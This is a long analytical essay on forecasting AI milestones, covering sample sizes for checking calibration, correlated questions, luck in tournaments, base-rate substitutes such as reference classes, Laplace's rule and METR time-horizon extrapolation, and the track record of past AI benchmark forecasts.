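Suppose a forecaster has given 60% to many events and 70% to many others, and we want to know whether the second group really happens more often. This is the same problem as comparing pass rates in two groups of students. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number needed in each group:

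n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true frequencies. The constant 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when the frequencies are equal. The constant 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For 60% against 70%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 350.

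| Grades compared | Independent settled questions needed at each grade |
| --- | --- |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,500 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% and 3% | about 770 |

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different formula, which gives 356 instead of 354 for the first row, so the choice of formula hardly matters. But Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference requires a sample about four times as large.

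To show that her 12% means something different from her 10%, a forecaster would need about 7,700 settled questions at just those two values. No individual forecaster comes close to that many, and even the whole GJP data set used in the rounding tests had only 380 questions.

Even this is a low bar, because passing the test shows only that the two frequencies differ. To show that rounding 60% and 70% to 65% would be a mistake, she would need evidence that the slope is above one half, meaning that the true frequencies differ by more than five points. If they actually differ by ten points, that takes about 1,400 questions at each grade.

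Comparing original forecasts with their rounded versions uses the data more efficiently, because it includes every forecast and scores both versions on the same outcomes. MacKay derives the variance of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores, and we can treat the rounded forecasts as the second forecaster's. For the calibrated forecaster who uses the whole scale evenly, detecting the loss from rounding to seven equal bins would take about 3,100 independent questions, again at 80% power and the 5% level. Bins ten points wide would require about 6,300.

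Far fewer questions are needed when rounding moves a forecast a long way and the outcome is nearly certain. If a forecaster correctly says 1% and the test replaces it with 7.1%, the same approximation gives about 80 questions. The approximation is rough here, because we would expect fewer than one of the 80 events to happen. Still, it helps explain how a few hundred questions were enough to detect large losses among the GJP's superforecasters.

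### Questions with a shared cause

All these numbers assume that the outcomes are independent. In trials where students learn in classes, the students in one class tend to do well or badly together, so researchers need more of them. If m questions share a cause in the same way, and the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, the formula that Naqvi and colleagues give for such trials implies that the questions are worth

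m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones when we estimate an overall frequency. With 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about 5. A thousand questions with the same correlation would still be worth only about 5, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

Even a correlation of 0.2 between AI milestones can make a sound forecast look badly miscalibrated. Suppose progress over the next three years will be either fast or slow, with equal probability. Each of 50 milestones has a 72% chance in the fast case and a 28% chance in the slow one, and the milestones are independent once we know the speed. This produces a correlation of about 0.2. A forecaster who doesn't know the speed should give each milestone 50%, for an expected total of 25. But she will probably see about 36 or about 14 of them happen.

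Her rival could give all 50 milestones 72%, in effect betting on fast progress. If progress is fast, the rival's expected Brier score is 0.20, against 0.25 for the honest forecaster. If it is slow, the rival gets 0.40. On average the rival does worse, but has about an even chance of coming out clearly ahead. Paleka and colleagues warn that this kind of bet can top a forecasting leaderboard, and they quote the winner of a 2022 contest who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Distinguishing good judgement about individual milestones from a lucky guess about the common cause requires several periods with different causes at work, not just many questions from one period.

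There is good evidence that different AI abilities improve together, which suggests that AI milestones depend at least partly on a common cause. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the scores of 96 AI model configurations on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise gives each model one capability number and finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well, although some models are unusually good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics.

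These results can't be turned directly into a value for ρ, because they describe how scores vary between models, whereas ρ depends on how outcomes differ from what forecasters expected. If everyone correctly foresees steady progress on all twelve benchmarks, the scores will rise together without surprising anyone. Release date does explain part of the pattern. When Zhu removed its effect in a related analysis, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to about 60%. The remaining common factor is still large, so an unexpected speed-up or slow-down would probably affect many milestones at once.

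*ForecastBench* (2024), which compares the forecasting ability of AI systems and people, treats its questions as independent in its statistical tests. It acknowledges that this could make the results look more certain than they are, but cites the wide range of topics and sources as some reason for less concern. A set of questions that are all about AI progress lacks that variety.

Correlation distorts estimates of calibration most. In the fast case above, events that warranted 60% and events that warranted 70% would both happen more often than forecast, but the 70% events could still happen more often than the 60% events. A shared cause that changes both groups' rates by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. This helps only if the groups are otherwise similar. If most of the 70% forecasts are about software and most of the 60% forecasts are about robots, a surprise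 in robotics alone could create or remove a difference.

Questions can also depend on each other because only one of them can come true. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the others, and one of the favourites wins. She looks less calibrated, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are clearly more useful and have a better average Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

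### Luck and skill in tournaments

Testing whether one person is a better forecaster overall is only a little easier than checking two grades. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is always ten points off. On events with a 50% chance, the error worsens the second forecaster's score by 0.01 per question on average, but luck moves the difference between their scores by about 0.1 on a single question. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

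Smaller errors take far more questions to detect. If one person correctly says 12% each time and another says 10%, the second still has a 16% chance of being ahead after about 1,050 questions, by the same method.

MacKay won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 points per match over 64 matches, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, a margin of about 0.02 would be convincing, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

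Winning a tournament can be even weaker evidence of accuracy when there are many contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were too high or too low by a fixed amount, with the direction chosen at random. A contestant with an error of 10 percentage points beat one with an error of 15 about three-quarters of the time. But when 300 contestants competed, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best never won.

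The best forecasters in this simulation give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones do worse on average, but their errors vary widely, and among so many people a few have errors that happen to match the outcomes. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might expect.

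This is a reason not to treat first place as proof of skill, but it is weaker evidence against the GJP's method of selecting superforecasters. Aldous assumes that people's errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so it is harder for one to pull ahead by luck. The GJP also selected a group instead of a single winner, and the group stayed accurate.

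*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven language models as forecasters and attributed 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores to the question and only 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to measure the model's share well, and human forecasters may differ more from each other. But if question difficulty matters this much, a Brier score of 0.10 on one set of milestones can't usefully be compared with 0.15 on another, so forecasters have to answer the same questions.

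### When the difference matters for a decision

A difference between two forecasts can matter even when it is too small to verify, and some real differences have no practical effect. Suppose a precaution costs 2 and completely prevents a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the event, so the precaution is worth taking if the probability is above 2%. Someone should therefore skip it if the forecast is 1% and take it if the forecast is 3%. The precaution is worth taking at both 40% and 45%, so someone who faces only this choice gains nothing from knowing which of those forecasts is right.

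Aldous and Bruss calculate the expected loss from using a wrong probability in choices like this. Their example is a couple who must choose between an indoor and an outdoor wedding before they know the weather. If the estimate and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold, the error causes no loss. If they are on opposite sides, the expected loss is proportional to the distance between the true probability and the threshold. The precaution has a threshold of 2%, so acting on 1% when the true probability is 3% gives an expected loss of (3% − 2%) × 100, or 1. Acting on 3% when the true probability is 1% also gives an expected loss of 1.

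The Brier score ranks these errors the other way round, with a penalty of 0.0025 for confusing 40% with 45% and 0.0004 for confusing 1% with 3%. This would be reasonable if we knew nothing about the reader's decision, because the loss from a wrong probability, averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, is proportional to the squared error that the Brier score uses. But a cheap precaution against a very large loss always has a threshold close to zero. The log score is a better guide there, since it penalizes confusing 1% with 3% about twice as heavily as confusing 40% with 45%.

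The threshold depends on the decision. If the precaution cost 42 instead of 2, a reader would want to know whether the probability was 40% or 45%, but wouldn't need to distinguish 1% from 3%. So a forecast for readers with different decisions needs finer grades than any one of them will use.

We can also calculate how much it is worth to distinguish 1% from 3%. Suppose the decision-maker thinks the two are equally plausible. Taking the precaution costs 2, and going without it costs 2 on average. If she knew which number was right, she would skip the precaution at 1% and take it at 3%, for an average cost of 1.5. She should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.5 to find out, a quarter of the cost of the precaution.

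A forecaster's record is unlikely to show a decision-maker whether the difference between a 1% and a 3% forecast carries information. Showing that the forecaster's 3% events happen more often than her 1% events would take about 770 independent settled questions at each grade, and those questions don't exist for unprecedented AI capabilities. The decision-maker has to judge the number by the forecaster's reasons for it, including whatever the forecaster used in place of a base rate.

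## What can replace a base rate for something that has never happened?

Some philosophers and economists have argued that nothing can replace a base rate. In their view, a probability summarises how often something happens across many similar cases, so a number for an event without similar cases means nothing. Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among these sceptics. In a 1937 article, Keynes contrasted roulette, life expectancy and the weather with matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for the second group: "We simply do not know." In 1921, the economist Frank Knight had similarly distinguished "risk", meaning chances that people can measure from a group of like cases, from "uncertainty", meaning situations too unusual to belong to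 any group.

One reply is that all events are unique in some way, a point Mellers and colleagues take from a 1993 work by Berry. No two elections have the same candidates and the same economy, yet we still calculate base rates from past elections. Whether an event has precedents depends on how broadly we describe it.

The GJP combined its members' forecasts of events that had no exact precedent, and 86% of almost a million combined forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Random guessing would get half right. This is a low bar, because always betting against change also works well when most questions resolve as "no". But together with the superforecasters' scores, the result is hard to square with the view that numbers for unique events are meaningless.

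Neither reply settles which similar cases to count. In a classic example, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn supposed that nine in ten Englishmen who move to Madeira suffer for it, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there benefit. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so the two frequencies support opposite predictions about him. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Counting only Englishmen with tuberculosis would help, but each narrower description leaves fewer cases, and for a new AI capability the narrowest class is empty.

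One unprecedented milestone would be a METR estimate, by the end of 2027, that some AI system has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours (about a working week), up from 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. A forecaster could treat this as one more benchmark for AI to master, a technological breakthrough, or a point further along a curve. The rest of this section covers what each description implies.

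### A wider reference class

The simplest substitute is to count events of a broader kind. For a new AI benchmark, a forecaster can look at how long earlier benchmarks took to go from launch to saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

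To replace "often" with a frequency, she needs a list of benchmarks and how long each took to saturate. Suppose her list has 20 benchmarks. Twelve saturated within two years, four lasted longer, and four are still open but less than two years old. Dividing 12 by 20 gives 60%, which treats the four young benchmarks as if they had already lasted two years. Leaving them out gives 12 out of 16, or 75%, but this is too high if some of the 12 are also less than two years old, because it counts young benchmarks only if they have saturated. She should count only benchmarks launched at least two years ago, whether or not they have saturated.

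A bigger worry is that the milestone may not resemble the benchmarks on the list. Designers usually aim for tasks a little beyond current systems, and people remember the benchmarks that attracted enough effort to be solved quickly. Nobody chose the 40-hour milestone that way, and it is about 13 times the May 2026 record.

If she sees the milestone as a breakthrough, she might instead count sudden jumps in the history of technology. Suppose she follows 40 technologies for 50 years each and finds ten jumps. That is ten in 2,000 years of observation, or 0.5% a year, and about 1% over two years. This rate is relevant only if ordinary progress would not be enough to reach 40 hours and a break with the existing trend would be needed.

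Her two counts are invented, but the gap between 75% and 1% comes from a real disagreement about what kind of event this is. More data on either class wouldn't resolve it. The GJP trained forecasters to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case, which works best when the classes give similar rates. A forecaster who wants to know whether a president will lose office within three months can count by region, decade or type of regime, and will usually get a small number each time.

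### A constant yearly chance

Another approach uses only the number of years in which the event could have happened and didn't. Assume that the milestone has the same unknown chance p each year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. The probability of n years without success is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all values of p, which is 1/(n + 1). For n + k years it is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the probability that k more years pass without success, given n failures so far. The probability of at least one success in those k years is therefore

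k / (n + k + 1).

If a milestone has not occurred in n years of counting, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it will occur in the next year. This estimate depends heavily on when the count begins.

| Start of the count | Failures by the end of 2025 | Probability of success in 2026 or 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956, when AI became a research field | 70 | 2.7% |
| 2019, the earliest models on METR's chart | 7 | 20% |
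| 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 | 3 | 33% |

Laplace's rule also gives implausible answers early on. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given any goal a 50% chance of success in the first year. If she had counted in months instead, she would have given it a 50% chance in the first month.

Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2021, addresses this by letting the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. She can base it on how often other ambitious research programmes have succeeded. If she sets it at 1/m, the probability of success in the next k years after n failures becomes

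k / (m + n + k − 1),

which is the same as before when m is 2. Davidson was interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and his central value for the first year was 1/300. Counting from 1956, there were 65 failures by the end of 2020, so the probability of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/380, or about 4%. He also tried counting growth in research effort and computing power instead of calendar years, and ended with a central estimate of about 8%.

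A first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start date of 1956 give the 40-hour milestone a 0.5% chance of being reached by the end of 2027. Few people who have looked at METR's chart would accept that number. The calculation counts every year since 1956 as an identical failure, including the years in which the time horizon grew from seconds to hours. Each of those years lowers the forecast, although progress towards a goal should raise it. Davidson left out such evidence to give forecasters a starting point they could update. For a milestone on a well-measured curve, the final forecast depends mostly on that update.

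### Extrapolating a measured trend

A forecaster with a measured trend can extend it to the threshold, such as a time horizon of 40 hours. METR fits an exponential curve, on which the time horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The horizon has to grow from 3.1 hours to 40, a factor of 12.9. This takes log₂(12.9), or 3.69, doublings.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, 19.8 months before 31 December 2027. The milestone requires 3.69 doublings, so it arrives in time only if the average doubling time is at most about 5.4 months (19.8 / 3.69).

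The last step is to decide how likely that is. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about the doubling time is lognormal, which means that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve. She sets a median m and a spread of 0.4, so that about two-thirds of her probability lies between m divided by 1.5 and m multiplied by 1.5. Then

probability = Φ(ln(5.37/m) / 0.4),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a median of 4 months, ln(5.37/4) is 0.295, dividing by 0.4 gives 0.74, and 77% of the curve lies below 0.74.

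| Median doubling time | Probability of 40 hours by the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| 4 months | 77% |
| 5.5 months | 48% |
| 7 months | 25% |

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, helps to show that these medians are all defensible. In January 2026, when the best 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted what it would be at the end of the year. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the recent trend might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

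Growing from five hours to 15, 24 or 40 hours in twelve months means doubling every 7.6, 5.3 or 4 months. A lognormal curve through the two outer doubling times has a median of 5.5 months and a spread of 0.38, which almost exactly matches the middle row of the table. Cotra was forecasting the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. A forecaster with her uncertainty would therefore give the 40-hour milestone a probability of about 48%. Someone who trusted only the recent trend would give it closer to 77%, and someone who trusted only a slow long-run trend would give it closer to 25%.

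Small disagreements about the trend also matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes how METR estimates human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler reasonably calls this robust, but making the median doubling time 10% shorter than 5.5 months raises the forecast from 48% to 58%, and making it 10% longer lowers the forecast to 38%. Halving the assumed spread to 0.2 also has a large effect, raising the 77% to 93% and lowering the 25% to 9%.

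The calculation also assumes that the curve stays exponential. METR chose this shape because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But METR acknowledges that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown. Growth could also speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first can take up to 6.2 months, and the middle forecast rises from 48% to 61%.

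Part of the past growth may have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The stretch from 3 hours to 40 is well past that easy range, so a doubling time estimated partly from systems that were crossing the easy range could be too short.

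### What newer data do to the forecast

Data from the autumn of 2026 mostly raise the forecast. METR spent August to October at the AI company Anthropic, examining how much AI had sped up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Dividing a doubling time of seven months by 1.9 gives about 3.7 months, which raises the forecast from 25% to more than 80%. Using the ends of the interval instead gives forecasts of 64% and 97%.

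This adjustment is rough because it applies one company's acceleration to the trend for all leading systems and assumes that a given rise in the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings. It also shouldn't be applied to the four-month trend, which may already include some of that acceleration. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

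Progress since May also changes the starting point. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours instead of 3 hours and 6 minutes. It also compares later systems' performance on real work with what people infer from a general capability index. This comparison implies an 80% horizon of about 8.8 hours on METR's scale by October 2026. That figure is inferred rather than measured on METR's tasks, but it allows a second calculation with 14 months left.

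| Assumption | Median 4 months | Median 5.5 months | Median 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 h 06 min in May 2026 | 77% | 48% | 25% |
| 4 hours in May 2026 | 84% | 58% | 34% |
| 3 h 06 min in May, each doubling 10% shorter | 86% | 61% | 37% |
| 8.8 hours at the end of October 2026 | 88% | 65% | 41% |

Naam argues that the index-based estimate is badly misleading, because AI does far worse on real work. Using the companies' own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Going from 16 minutes to 40 hours takes 7.2 doublings. To fit these into 14 months, each would have to take less than two months. Even with a median doubling time of four months, the probability of reaching 40 hours by then is only about 3%.

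The two series measure different things. METR's estimate determines whether the milestone, as written, has been met, so the forecast should start from METR's scale. Someone who wants to know when AI will do a week of real research work shouldn't use the same number.

The real-work data can also look more favourable, depending on what the forecaster extrapolates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. If success keeps rising by the same number of percentage points per month, it will reach 80% in about 14 months, around the end of 2027. If it rises steadily in log-odds, it will get there in 11 months, but two measurements are too few to show which trend is right.

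For the 40-hour milestone, reasonable choices of doubling time, starting point and curve give probabilities from 25% to 88%. The difference between a forecast of 48% and one of 50% is far smaller than the difference between these models. The milestone is also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its values unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

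### Splitting the milestone into steps

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two methods. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. This approach doesn't require a past meltdown, because pumps and valves have failed often enough to have base rates.

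A forecaster can do the same with the 40-hour milestone:

- By the autumn of 2027, some company has released a system that can do such tasks: 60%.
- If so, METR has enough long tasks to measure a horizon of 40 hours: 50%.
- If both are true, METR tests the system and publishes its estimate before the deadline: 80%.

Multiplying these invented numbers gives 24%. The last step has something like an ordinary base rate, because the forecaster can check how often METR has published results within a few months of a release. But after splitting the milestone into steps, she still has to estimate the 60% from a trend or a reference class, because it has no base rate.

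When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each probability after the first must be conditional on the earlier steps, and forecasters easily forget this. Suppose a milestone requires three advances, each with a 50% chance when considered alone. If the advances are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But suppose research is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each advance has an 80% chance in the fast case and 20% in the slow one. All three then happen 51% of the time in the fast case and 1% in the slow one. The average is 26%, about twice the estimate that assumes independence.

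The number of steps can also bias the result. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 90% will get at most 35% for a chain of ten, however likely each step is. A chain also leaves out any route to the milestone that the forecaster hasn't thought of.

Jackson and colleagues see the same difficulty with applying reactor methods to AI. To use those methods, analysts must list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. In one adaptation they describe, analysts trace pathways from an AI system's characteristics to harm and report bands of risk instead of single probabilities. Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each probability depends on the events that lead to it. The network handles dependence between events properly, but experts must supply many conditional probabilities, and well-calibrated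 ones are hard to get. The paper is about harm, but forecasters have the same problem when they try to list the routes to a new capability.

### Blending the estimates

Forecasters usually combine several of these methods. The GJP's training advised them to average multiple estimates from polls, models or experts. To average probabilities, a forecaster chooses weights that add up to 100%. The three trend forecasts of 77%, 48% and 25% average to 50%. Laplace's rule with a start in 2019 gives 20%, and the chain of steps gives 24%. Weighting these three results at 60%, 20% and 20%, respectively, gives 39%, while equal weights give 31%.

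Forecasters have to choose the weights by judgement, but the choice isn't arbitrary. Those who think the trend is informative should give little weight to Laplace's rule, which ignores it. The chain of steps takes its first number from the trend, so counting the two as separate evidence would partly count the trend twice. The weights should also depend on past accuracy, including whether simple extrapolation has beaten people's judgement.

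New data should change the weights. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two models, one with a median doubling time of four months and the other with a median of seven, and her combined forecast is 51%. If a new measurement is three times as likely under the four-month model, the weights become 75% and 25% by Bayes' rule. Her forecast then rises to 64%, before she updates the starting point.

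Cotra received such a measurement within weeks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. She concluded that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. The central estimate implied a doubling time of two months, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from five hours, a four-month doubling time would have led to about 7.7 hours by the time Opus 4.6 was released, and a seven-month doubling time to about 6.4. Both are inside the interval, so this result alone shouldn't have much changed the relative probability of those two doubling times. It was stronger evidence that her upper range was too low than it was for any particular doubling time.

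The forecaster needs to publish one number for scoring, but she can also publish the conditional forecasts behind it, such as "50% overall, 77% if the doubling time is around four months, 25% if it is around seven." The range shows how much the answer depends on the assumed doubling time. Readers with their own views about the trend can change the weights, and they can check the forecast against the actual doubling time, which will become clearer long before the deadline at the end of 2027.

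Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than treating them as point estimates. They note that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable those are. They suggest that governments choose observable triggers for revisiting their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. This is good advice for deciding which futures to prepare for, but a planner with a limited budget must also decide how much to spend on each, and that depends at least roughly on how likely each one is.

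### Intervals instead of points

Some philosophers and statisticians argue that when the evidence is thin, a rational person's belief is better represented by a set of probabilities, with a lower and an upper limit, than by a single number. They call these *imprecise probabilities*. The limits can be read as betting prices. If a forecaster's interval for the milestone is 25% to 77%, she would pay up to $25 for a ticket worth $100 if the milestone is reached, and she would sell such a ticket for $77 or more. At prices in between, she isn't committed to buying or selling.

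The main argument for giving an interval is that a single number hides how much evidence lies behind it. A forecaster may give 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to the 40-hour milestone. One new report from METR could move her milestone forecast to 64%, but she is unlikely to learn anything before the toss that would change her coin forecast. Intervals would show this difference. Mellers and colleagues mention a related idea that decision theorists call the congruence principle, under which people should express probabilities only as precisely as they can justify. By that standard, a forecaster whose models range from 25% to 77% should not say 52%.

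Her interval can be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100 if the milestone arrives. It is worth taking if the milestone's probability is above 40%, but her interval includes values on both sides of 40%, so she can't use it to decide. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it is the wrong one if the probability is above 40%.

She could adopt a rule for such cases, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. Her worst expected loss without the precaution is 77, so she pays 40 for it. If someone then offers her the ticket worth 100 for 40, she refuses, because its lowest expected value is 25. Both deals cost 40 and are worth 100 to her if the milestone arrives, yet she accepts one and refuses the other. In effect, she used 77% for the first decision and 25% for the second. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that guarding against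 losses is reasonable when the evidence is poor. But then her choices depend on more than her beliefs about the milestone and the amounts at stake.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection in 2010. Suppose a forecaster is offered a bet that loses 10 if the milestone arrives and wins 15 if it doesn't, then immediately offered a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if her probability is an interval of 25% to 77%, each bet has a negative expected value at one end, so most theories of imprecise probability would let her turn down both. Any single probability would make at least one bet worth taking. Some defenders of these theories answer that if she knows both bets are coming, she should evaluate them together and accept the pair. That secures the gain in this case, but she may not know what the next offer will be.

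Intervals are also hard to score. An interval from 0% to 100% can never be wrong, and a rule that rewards narrow intervals encourages forecasters to claim more certainty than they have. Keynes himself granted that people have to act, and that they then behave as if they had weighed each outcome by its probability. When a decision can't wait, using the forecaster's best single estimate makes that weighing explicit.

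The interval is more useful when the decision can wait. If a company loses little by putting off the precaution for six months, it may learn in that time whether time horizons are doubling every four months or every seven. That information could change its choice, because it should pay for the precaution if the probability is 77% but not if it is 25%. A company given only the 50% figure would have no reason to wait.

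## How accurate have numerical forecasts of AI milestones been?

The outcomes of some older numerical forecasts of AI milestones are now known, although nobody can yet check forecasts for the end of 2027. One of the best-documented records starts in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how AI systems would score on four benchmarks.

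### Steinhardt's contests

Steinhardt's research group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos, and the other tested whether it could recognise objects in pictures altered to fool it.

The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over the possible scores, so the actual score fell at some percentile of her forecast. If she is calibrated, half of the actual scores fall above her 50th percentile and one in twenty above her 95th.

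In August 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the following June. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tail of the forecasts. AI improved somewhat faster than they expected on videos and somewhat slower on altered pictures, but they had given those results reasonable probability.

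The size of the error on MATH depended heavily on timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a system Google published on the day the question settled. Steinhardt puts the previous record at about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about the pace of progress, because their central forecast didn't reach 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought a prediction of 50% by 2025 surprisingly bold.

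Hypermind's interface may explain part of the error, since it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that without this limit his range for MMLU would have included the result. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool without this limit, and the best score in 2022 was already around the group's 75th percentile for 2026.

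A reference class might have helped forecasters more than a better interface. One reader pointed out that scores on Lambada, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader argued, admittedly in hindsight, that forecasters should have put the chance of even an 80% score on MATH above 5%.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following June. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he judges that the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month longer to decide, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two published methods should already give about 74.2%. The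 forecasters may not have kept up with the research.

He also compared his reasoning with what happened. Before the result, he had listed the improvements that might raise MATH scores, and most of them happened, but he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He acknowledges that two results are too few to show that he was calibrated, but this comparison gives some further evidence that he wasn't just lucky.

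### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's (GJP) tournaments could react to news until a question closed.

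By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI progressed faster on four benchmarks than either group expected. QuALITY, in the table below, tests whether AI can answer questions about long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
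| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.7 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 4.3 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 3.1 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.0 |

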